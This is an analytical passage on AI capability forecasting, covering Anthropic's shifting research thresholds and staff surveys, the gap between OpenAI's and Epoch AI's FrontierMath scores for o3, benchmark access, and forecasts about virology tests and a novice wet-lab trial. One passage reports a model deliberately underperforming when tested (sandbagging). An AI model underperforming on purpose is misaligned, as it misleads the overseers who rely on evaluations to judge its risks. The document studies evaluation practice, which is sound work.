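| Who they were | Mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | Research and infrastructure staff, not only heavy users |
| Question | Can the model completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher? | Is it more likely than not that three months of better tools would make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher? |
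| Result that would rule the threshold out | Under half say yes, and the median productivity gain is below 3 times | None set in advance |
| First answers | No one thought it had crossed the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | 11 said this was unlikely, 3 likely, and 2 that it was already possible |
| Result used in the decision | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16 |

In the Opus 4.5 survey, the choice of average determined whether participants' reported output was above the limit of 3 times their normal output. The median gain was 100%, or twice as much work, while the mean gain was 220%, or 3.2 times as much. A median is a sensible choice for a small group, since a few enthusiasts can pull up a mean, but the company could defend either.

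Five of the 16 people in the Opus 4.6 survey initially gave answers that pointed to "yes". According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, several of the five also gave answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and found that each either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could become a replacement.

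Checking inconsistent answers is good practice, but Anthropic describes following up only with the people who had said yes, so the count could only fall. Some of the eleven who said no may also have misunderstood the question, or might have changed their minds after a conversation. The five were discussing their answers with their employer, which had a stake in what they said, and this could have influenced them without anyone intending it.

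The follow-up may not have changed the decision, since five out of 16 (31%) would still have met the previous survey's "under half" condition. But "0 of 16" suggests a much clearer result than "5 of 16 before we asked again". The sample is also small. If one in six comparable employees would have said yes, a random group of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

The change in the sample makes the two surveys hard to compare. Anthropic thought that heavy users might have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, and that people with little experience of the model couldn't judge it well. Both concerns are reasonable, but the first is a reason to include people who use the model less, and the second is a reason to exclude them. In November, someone forecasting the next survey's result would have needed to know whom Anthropic would survey and what it would ask them.

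The new question also asked staff to forecast what three months of better tools could do. With an experimental set of tools, Opus 4.6 made the low-level code 427 times faster, more than double its result with the standard set. Anthropic saw this as a sign that current tools might be holding the model back. Its staff had also used Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to fix the software that ran the tests and to analyse the results. Anthropic did not think this posed a significant risk for this model but warned that it could for later ones.

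Anthropic called its case for a "no" "more tenuous than for any previous model", and conceded that the judgment had become more subjective than it liked. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* confirms that the survey of 16 employees was Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers. Anthropic had argued on that basis that the risk from automated research was very low.

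Under Anthropic's policy, a model that crossed the threshold needed a written argument that it was unlikely to cause serious harm by pursuing goals of its own. In November 2025 the company had already promised to write these "sabotage risk reports" for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold. Anthropic therefore had much less reason to prefer finding that a model hadn't crossed, but also much less reason to find out whether it had, so a forecast about the threshold became less likely to be resolved carefully.

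### A forecast that outlived its threshold

Anthropic also made a new forecast in the Opus 4.6 system card. It expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross the entry-level researcher threshold. Nineteen days later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that contained the threshold.

Williams and Freund describe the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The old policy had two research thresholds, one for replacing an entry-level researcher and a higher one for dramatically accelerating AI development. The new policy kept only a version of the higher one, which a model would meet if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into a single year.

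Even if "high probability" had meant an 80% chance within a year, nobody could score the forecast without knowing whether a model had crossed the old threshold, and Anthropic's policy no longer requires it to determine that. If such forecasts were dropped from the record, a company could erase an embarrassing prediction by rewriting a threshold. Counting them as wrong would penalize companies for improving their definitions. Anthropic could avoid both problems by continuing to ask its staff whether a model has crossed the old threshold.

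Anthropic has since changed the replacement threshold twice. In April 2026 it specified that the threshold meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives an example. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

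The July revision dealt with a different ambiguity. Suppose shortages of chips and data would have cut progress to a third of its former pace, but AI systems doing research made up the whole loss. Progress would then be three times as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, because such a trend might continue without speeding up. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

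Under the current wording, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, plausibly caused by AI. An outsider would struggle to check the second condition because it requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI. An expected doubling is enough, so Anthropic could resolve a forecast about the threshold by making another forecast.

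Anthropic has assessed some newer models by comparing them with earlier ones. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier of capabilities beyond Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and that the risk of catastrophe remained low. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5. This is an efficient way to assess a model that adds little, but it relies on the earlier model's assessment. If that assessment was wrong, those of its successors will be wrong too.

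### Which old forecasts can still be scored

Anthropic has changed its thresholds and tests repeatedly since 2024, and the changes affect forecasts differently.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Can a forecast under the old wording still be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Reported replacing the autonomy tasks in its 2023 policy, and turned the autonomy threshold into a checkpoint for further testing | The new tasks were a better test of work that takes experts two to eight hours, and the old ability level did not call for ASL-3 | Only if someone runs the old tasks on later models |
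| 31 March 2025 | Split the research threshold into replacing an entry-level researcher and dramatically accelerating AI development | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 | Yes, because the old threshold covered either ability |
| February 2026 | Made the mark in a virology trial stricter, from under 25% of possible critical failures to under 10% | The new mark better reflects the obstacles to carrying out a protocol in a laboratory | Yes, from the published failure counts |
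| 24 February 2026 | Replaced both research thresholds with one for doubling the pace of progress | Part of a full rewrite: risk depends on all developers, and fixed lists of future safeguards were too rigid | Probably for dramatic acceleration, but for an entry-level researcher only if Anthropic keeps checking |
| 2 April 2026 | Specified that the doubling refers to AI capabilities | Readers had pointed out the ambiguity | Only if the forecaster said which meaning they had in mind |
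| 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To follow the danger more closely | Only if someone applies the old wording to later models |
| 8 July 2026 | Excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown | A steady pace does not suggest runaway progress | Yes, unless such a case occurs |

The easiest threshold change to follow is in the virology trial, where experts used a model to help write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Deloitte's scoring scheme had 18 possible critical failures. An average below 4.5 used to count as an important warning sign, but now the average has to be below 1.8. The groups averaged 5.6 failures with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, so neither model met either threshold. If a later model averaged 3, a forecast that it would meet the threshold would be right under the old one and wrong under the new one.

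In 2025, Anthropic's higher biology threshold concerned substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Since May 2026, it has concerned whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The weapon must also have the potential to do at least as much harm as Covid-19. A model might speed up a state programme without being able to replace such a specialist, so finding that it doesn't meet the new threshold would not settle a forecast made under the old one.

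Alongside the 2024 changes, Anthropic disclosed in a self-review that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. Poor elicitation distorts forecasts as well as judgments about current models. If a model scores 40% when it could have scored 55%, the threshold looks further away than it is, and anyone who extends the trend will predict too late a crossing date. When testers later improve their methods, the scores jump, and part of the jump will look like faster progress.

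The same review concerned the sixfold scaling buffer in the 2023 policy, which was meant to ensure that a model that passed its tests would still be below the threshold after a large increase in scale. Setting such a buffer requires predicting how dangerous abilities grow as models get bigger. Anthropic said its techniques could not predict this confidently, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It dropped the number from the policy and asked for informal estimates instead. Four months later, it forecast a "substantial probability" for its next model. The vague wording may have honestly reflected the limits of its methods.

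### Moving the thresholds or repairing them

Critics say Anthropic relaxes its commitments as they come due. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but released Opus 4 without publicly defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and pointed to Anthropic's website, which has past versions of the policy and descriptions of major changes.

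Anthropic disclosed these changes more fully in the policy's changelog than on its public updates page. In the changelog entry for March 2025, Anthropic says it decided not to keep a commitment to define the next level's tests in advance. The updates page entry for the same date doesn't mention this. Similarly, Anthropic describes the April 2026 revision as minor on the updates page, but says in the changelog that the new wording of the research threshold involved "some substantive changes". A forecaster would have had to compare documents to find out that a question had changed.

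Several of the changes in the table made a "yes" harder to reach, and none clearly made it easier. Anthropic stopped treating the original autonomy threshold as a trigger for ASL-3, made the virology mark stricter, dropped the lower research threshold, chose the more demanding meaning of "doubling", and excluded progress that only offsets a slowdown. If the errors in the early definitions had been random, some of the corrections should have made a "yes" easier to reach.

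One innocent explanation is that Anthropic deliberately set its early thresholds low, to be safe, and raised them as it learned more. It called the original autonomy tasks placeholders. A better definition may also have been hard to write in 2023, before models came close to these abilities. Anthropic also responded to some doubtful results by doing more work. It gave Opus 4 stronger protections without proof that the model needed them, and wrote a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 while maintaining that the model was below the threshold.

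Anthropic has acknowledged the incentive problem too. Williams and Freund explain that the company justified its 2026 policy rewrite partly by saying that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because that would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund think it is better for the company to admit such limits than to retain promises it would not follow, and they value the regular risk reports that the new policy requires. But they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

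If a model crosses the new research threshold and Anthropic withholds important details from the public version of its risk report, the company must still give the full report to an outside reviewer. Below the threshold, that review is mandatory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, asks for it. Raising the threshold therefore also delays the point at which an outsider is sure to check Anthropic's reasoning.

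Anthropic has already shown how to change a test and still settle old forecasts. When Deloitte updated its marking scheme, Anthropic published Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figure under the new scheme, so readers could see how much of the difference between models came from the scheme. For the virology trial, it published failure counts that anyone can compare with either mark. When it rewords a threshold, it could similarly judge its latest model under both the old and new definitions on the day of the change.

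## OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, run by the developer and by an outsider

Readers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result under both marking schemes, but only from Anthropic's own trial. When an outsider runs the same test, readers have a second result to compare. For OpenAI's reasoning model o3, the developer's and the outsider's results on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath differed by a factor of about two and a half.

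FrontierMath consists of several hundred problems, nearly all unpublished, that mathematicians wrote for the research institute Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark's original version. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and a computer checks the answer, which leaves far less room for judgment than grading a plan for acquiring a weapon.

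In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of the FrontierMath problems, when models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). On 18 April 2025, within days of o3's release, Epoch published a score of about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on a corrected version of the main problem set, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The reasons for the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3 apply equally to tests of dangerous capabilities, although mathematics is not one.

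### Accounting for the gap

Chance does not plausibly explain the 15-point gap between the two scores. The standard error, a measure of how much luck typically moves a score, is about 3 percentage points for 25% on 180 problems and just under 2 for 10% on 290. The gap is about four times the standard error of the difference.

Epoch had no part in OpenAI's December test, and the conditions differed in almost every respect:

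| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A preview version of o3 | The released o3, which OpenAI says is a different model |
| Problems | 180 | 290 |
| Computing time | More than the released model offers; amount unpublished | Epoch's standard limit, then about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem |
| Scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its attempts | Unpublished, possibly a more powerful internal one | Epoch's own, which lets the model run Python code |

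Epoch's test was therefore not a re-run in the strict sense, because it did not use the same model.

The change in problems cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means o3 solved 45. If the larger set contained all 180 and o3 solved none of the 110 additions, its score would fall to 45/290, or 16%. Epoch also published ten problems and left them out of its scoring. Even if all ten were among the 45, the score would be 35/290, or 12%. Under the less extreme assumption that o3 solved the additional problems at half its earlier rate, its score would be about 20%.

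The change of model and the cut in computing time could explain much more. The nonprofit ARC Prize tested both versions of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that people find easy and AI models find hard. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the preview's scores as 76% with limited computing and 88% with far more. The released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. If o3's FrontierMath score had fallen in the same proportion, it would have dropped from 25% to between 12% and 17%. This is a rough estimate, since scores on different tests may not change by the same proportion. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, which may account for some of its lead on the puzzles.

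For the smaller o3-mini, there is less doubt that OpenAI and Epoch tested the same model. In its release announcement, OpenAI (2025) reported a provisional figure of over 32% of FrontierMath problems solved on the first attempt, with high reasoning effort and Python. Epoch's test of o3-mini at high effort gave 11%, according to its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer. If both tested the released model, the threefold gap must come from the scaffold, computing time and choice of problems. By the same arithmetic as before, the choice of problems could lower 32% only to about 17%.

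OpenAI had also published lower figures. Glazer pointed out that its announcements of o3 and o3-mini each contained two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch's April result roughly matched the lower December score, so it didn't show that OpenAI had made up its scores. The higher score got the attention, and Glazer did not know what it meant. He suggested it came from some mixture of tools, scaffolding, extreme amounts of computing and majority voting, in which a model answers many times and submits its most common answer. He was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model.

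Without OpenAI's settings, nobody outside the company can say how many of the 15 points came from each cause. A proper re-run would need the preview model, the original 180 problems, the December scaffold and as much computing as OpenAI used.

### A 20% pass mark

Suppose a forecaster in November 2024 had given a 30% chance that OpenAI's next family of reasoning models would score at least 20% on FrontierMath by the end of April. The answer, and the forecaster's Brier score, would have depended on which result the resolver used.

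| Result | Score | Reaches 20%? | Brier score for the 30% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's higher figure for o3 | Just over 25% | Yes | 0.49 |
| OpenAI's lower figure for o3 | At most 10% | No | 0.09 |
| Epoch's figure for the released o3 | About 10% | No | 0.09 |
| OpenAI's figure for o3-mini with Python | Over 32% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Epoch's figure for o3-mini | 11% | No | 0.09 |

Either answer would be defensible, because a question about the most that anyone could get from the model should resolve "yes", while one about what customers could get should probably resolve "no". For a dangerous capability, the first question usually matters more to the developer's own security, because someone who steals the model can spend as much on computing as they can afford. The forecaster had to choose between the questions in November, since anyone choosing after seeing the results would always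 pick the one that gave the better Brier score. A pass mark of 5% or 40% would have avoided the dispute, because every o3 and o3-mini result that was clearly above or below 20% was also below 40% and, almost as surely, above 5%.

A similar gap appeared in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor to the earlier puzzles. According to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, the model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and did almost perfectly with a custom adapter. The outcome of a forecast with a pass mark of 80% would again have depended on which setup was used.

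### Who owned the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained in January 2025 that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had the solutions to most of them. Epoch had announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, because the contract required the company's permission to disclose its involvement. Epoch received permission shortly before the o3 announcement and then acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper, but did not yet explain who owned the problems or had access to them.

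Many of the mathematicians had not known of OpenAI's involvement either. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that contributors signed confidentiality agreements and avoided emailing their problems, but that Epoch had not told them an AI company would receive the work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied under the post that this was a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the material. The Decoder reported the same promise.

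A developer that has a benchmark's problems and answers can benefit from them even if it is barred from training on them. Several people replying to the post noted that it can test many experimental models and keep the design choices that raise the score. This gradually fits the model to the benchmark even though no problem enters the training data. None of them showed that OpenAI had done this. Glazer, commenting in the same discussion, personally believed that the 25% was legitimate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it ran its own test.

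Epoch responded by preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, though OpenAI would still own the problems and see the questions. The economist Paul Romer objected to this in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* and wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. On a strict definition, held-out tasks are ones the developer has not seen at all. A company that has the questions can hire mathematicians to solve them. Epoch later went further in its hardest tier, where it withholds both the questions and the solutions for 20 of the 48 unpublished problems.

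Later results do not show that OpenAI benefits from its access, but the samples are small. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 main problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the other 53. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the data are consistent with anything from no advantage to a very large one.

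In the hardest tier, by contrast, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of those it could not. Epoch AI concluded in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". That is fair, but the problems OpenAI could not see may be easier, which could hide a modest advantage from access. Testing models from companies without access on the same two groups of problems would help separate the effect of access from that of difficulty. Even a finding that access gave these later models no advantage would not establish whether it had helped o3 in December 2024.

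### How far elicitation moves a score

Epoch AI measured the effect of extra attempts by running GPT-5 on the main problem set 32 times. The table, from Epoch's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), shows the share of problems the model solved at least once.

| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

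A forecast with a pass mark of 40% would resolve "no" with four attempts and "yes" with eight. But the gains from extra attempts shrink quickly, because GPT-5 could solve some problems reliably and others hardly ever. Epoch gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. A score that levels off as a tester adds attempts is therefore some evidence of a limit, at least for that scaffold and prompting method.

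The single-attempt figure of 29% already included some extra elicitation, because it came from a run with ten times Epoch's usual token limit. GPT-5 had scored 25% under the usual limit. It had exceeded that limit on only 3% of problems, so luck probably contributed to the increase. Epoch adopted the higher limit for all its tests in November 2025, after more and more models had run out of tokens.

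Better tools can matter more than extra attempts. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 39% on 477 software engineering tasks from SWE-bench Verified with a publicly available scaffold, and 61% on the same tasks with an internal scaffold that OpenAI described as "maximum capability elicitation". On FrontierMath, ChatGPT agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved in any of the runs Epoch AI collected, and Epoch thinks this was because it could search the web. OpenAI ran those FrontierMath tests and Epoch marked the answers.

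Outsiders also make mistakes, and theirs often lower the score. Epoch AI meant to run GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, but a software bug ran it at medium. In a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch had to mark 21 of 290 problems wrong because of connection errors. The published score was 10%, but it could have been as high as 17% without these errors. When ARC Prize ran the released o3 at its high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were correct. Counting the missing answers as failures would have given about 30%. ARC Prize noticed that answers to the easier puzzles tended to come back first, and it kept both numbers off its leaderboard.

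### When the results agree

OpenAI's results sometimes match public ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 40.3% of FrontierMath's main problems with maximum reasoning effort. Aigazine describes publicly shared results, apparently from Epoch's leaderboard, in which GPT-5.2 also scored above 40% at two settings. By then Epoch had raised its token limit, which may have brought its conditions closer to OpenAI's.

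A model can get the same score twice by solving different problems. Epoch tested GPT-5 Pro twice on the hardest tier, once by hand through the ChatGPT website and once with its own scaffold. The model solved six of 48 problems each time but eight in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, so it solved only four in both runs. In another pair of runs, the model could easily have reached a pass mark of six once and missed it the other time.

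The closest comparison for a dangerous capability is the pair of tests on simulated network attacks that OpenAI and Irregular ran on GPT-5.3-Codex. Both showed a large improvement over the previous coding model, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's scenarios happened to suit the new one. The scores themselves are not comparable, because Irregular wrote its own challenges and OpenAI allowed 16 attempts at each scenario. A forecast with a pass mark of 85% would have resolved as "no" on OpenAI's result of 80% and "yes" on Irregular's 86%.

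An outsider who writes a new test, as Irregular did, can avoid faults in the developer's questions. But when the two results differ, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the questions or how each side ran its test. Repeating the developer's test on the same model shows more clearly whether the way it was run affects the result, although the two sides still need to decide in advance which result will count.

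### What repeating a test can catch

Re-running a test is a good way to catch selective reporting. If a score of 25% depends on a special scaffold or a huge computing budget, an outsider who uses ordinary settings will get a lower score, and the developer will have to explain the difference. An outsider who uses the developer's full settings can also check whether the published score was typical or the best of many runs.

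An outside run can also catch weak elicitation, provided the outsider is at least as good at elicitation as the developer. FrontierMath answers are almost impossible to guess, so an outsider who gets a clearly higher score on the same model has shown that the developer missed some of its ability. A lower score is harder to interpret. OpenAI had good reason to want a high mathematics score from o3 and presumably worked hard for it, whereas a developer testing whether a model can help make biological weapons may welcome a low score. An outsider with a basic scaffold and a small budget could then reach the same negative result as the developer without having seriously tested it.

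Rerunning a test does not correct faults in its questions, so someone has to check them. In June 2026, Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the FrontierMath problems after an audit, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. It had originally estimated that 7% were faulty. Scores rose across the board on the new version, although the Epoch AI newsletter notes that models kept similar rankings. OpenAI and Epoch had both tested o3 on the uncorrected problems, so their scores could have matched and still been wrong.

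A correct answer can come from a different ability than the one the test's author had in mind. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of the hardest problems after apparently finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work, and the problem's author had not known the paper existed. Epoch AI reasonably counted the solution, since its rules allow models to look up mathematics papers, and any other tester following those rules would have counted it too. Likewise, agreement between testers on a model's score on a written biology exam would not settle whether the model can help a novice in the laboratory.

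Another problem is that a model may underperform deliberately, as GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did in Apollo Research's tests. If it does so whenever it recognises a test, the developer and the outsider can get the same score, and both scores will be too low. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may understate its harmful capabilities. It also calls for secure access for independent third parties, which would let them look for signs of underperformance instead of only repeating the questions.

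## Forecasts about a virology test that outsiders ran

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic warned that their models might soon help novices make biological weapons. Each company was partly forecasting its own decision. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) describes a survey of people who had no control over the outcomes they were predicting. One question was when AI would match a team of expert virologists on a written test that a biosecurity nonprofit had built and was already using to evaluate models.

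The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. It included 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The Institute invited the superforecasters because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

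Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again for thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a given ability by early 2026. The table gives the median estimates for two of the scenarios. The superforecasters' figures come from the blog post *AI and Biological Risk*.

| Scenario | Experts | Superforecasters |
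|---|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the written test | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| AI helps 10% of non-experts make influenza virus, writes plausible attack plans, and helps non-experts obtain hazardous DNA 90% of the time | 2.3% | 3% |

TIME reported in a headline that AI could make pandemics five times more likely. The fivefold increase was the experts' estimate for the written test, while the superforecasters' estimate less than doubled. The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

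Nobody will soon learn which of these estimates was right. If no such epidemic happens in 2028, forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% will both get almost perfect Brier scores, about 0.00001 and 0.0002. Reading 1.5% as the risk once a model passes the test would also be a mistake. Most participants didn't expect a model to pass until after 2030, so when they imagined a pass by early 2026, they may have been imagining a world in which AI was advancing much faster in every way. The date of the pass was a better forecasting question because someone could check it within months.

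### How SecureBio built the test

Every model in OpenAI's February 2026 comparison beat the median expert on virology questions from the Virology Capabilities Test. The nonprofit SecureBio explains in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* how it made the test. It recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research, and 68 of them wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratories. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. The test covers methods that could be misused but leaves out the most hazardous material.

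SecureBio set a human baseline by giving virologists questions in their declared specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1% on the questions, which required them to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten.

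The virologists could have known their own fields well and still scored this low. On a question with seven statements, a virologist who judges each one correctly 80% of the time will get the whole question right only about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). The answer key also records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio found that individual experts were worse than it expected at identifying that consensus. Models were surprisingly good at it, perhaps because they had learned from the writing of so many specialists. In a few cases models consistently disagreed with the key, and SecureBio began to wonder how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

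OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions chosen for them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. If the Institute had asked when AI would match a typical virologist, the correct answer would have been a date ten months before the survey began.

### A forecast that was wrong by more than five years

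The Institute asked when AI would reach a harder threshold, outperforming the best of five teams of virologists. The median respondent said after 2030. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Institute measured how well such teams do only after it saw how much the experts' risk estimates rose in this scenario. Working with SecureBio, it found that o3 could already match a top team in April 2025, about two months after the survey ended. The Institute uses "matching" in some places and "outperforming" in others. An exact tie would meet only the first standard, but the median forecast was too far off for the difference in wording to make it correct.

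The error was so plain because the forecasters could not affect the score, and the companies whose models took the test did not write the questions, recruit the teams or announce the result. A developer that had made the same forecast about its own test could have compared its model with a stronger team, or counted only a laboratory trial, and defended either choice. In June 2025 OpenAI still judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold in biology. This is consistent with o3's result on the virology test, because "High" concerns help for novices, but it means one forecast about o3's biology skills could resolve "yes" while another resolved "no".

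The roles partly overlapped. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio co-authored the forecasting study and was testing models on the same questions while the survey was under way. TIME reports that the forecasters did not know about this testing. The forecast question specified the best of five teams, so nobody could switch the comparison to an average team afterwards, but whoever recruited the teams still influenced how good the best one was.

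SecureBio has financial interests too. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that it licenses its tests to several leading AI companies and receives grants from an industry group. An alarming result may increase demand for its tests, but its dependence on the companies could make it reluctant to report one. Still, it had much less at stake in this forecast than a developer has in a decision about its own safeguards.

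Independent testing exposed the error but did not improve the forecast. Participants were partly wrong about models that already existed, and they might have given much earlier dates if SecureBio had published its first scores before the survey.

Anyone making a new forecast about this test will also have to name the version. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the full length as 279 questions, 172 of which need images. The other 107 are text-only, compared with 101 in the original 322-question version, so the revision did more than remove questions.

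### What novices did in a laboratory

Carrying out an attack requires much more than passing the virology test. SecureBio itself says the test does not measure danger as such, since scientists use all the techniques every day for beneficial work. Mueller and Donoughe describe the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk as "an open question".

The best evidence on that link comes from a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading models of the time, including o3, without the filters that companies use to block dangerous answers. Participants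 had to work out the methods themselves, and the virus they were trying to produce was harmless.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Access to a model that had matched a top team of virologists on a written test made no detectable difference to whether novices finished. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas experts had written the test questions in precise technical language. The models also often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual skills more easily by watching.

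The trial does not show that AI was useless, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and a later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The researchers also left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and equipping a laboratory. They warn against treating the result as a worst case, and models have improved greatly since the trial.

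Zhang and colleagues got a very different result when novices worked only at their computers. Across eight sets of biology tasks, including the virology test, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Only ten people took the written tests, which is a small sample. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

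The two studies used many of the same models. A developer deciding in late 2025 whether its model gave novices meaningful help could have cited the computer tasks to answer yes or the laboratory trial to answer no. That choice would have determined whether its forecast came true.

People had also forecast the laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people what share of each group would finish the core tasks.

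| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist (17 people) | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster (30 people) | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters had badly underestimated AI on the written test, then overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. These errors could partly cancel out in a record that combined all forecasts about AI and biology, making them easy to miss. The virologists were the furthest off, but there were only 17 of them, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

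Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the median answer was 0.3%. Experts in the earlier survey gave the same estimate when no condition was attached, but o3 had since met the condition that was supposed to raise it to 1.5%. The two groups differed, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that forecasts of how people would react to a test result do not predict well how they do react. After hearing the results of the trial, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

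### Outside forecasters and a developer's own tests

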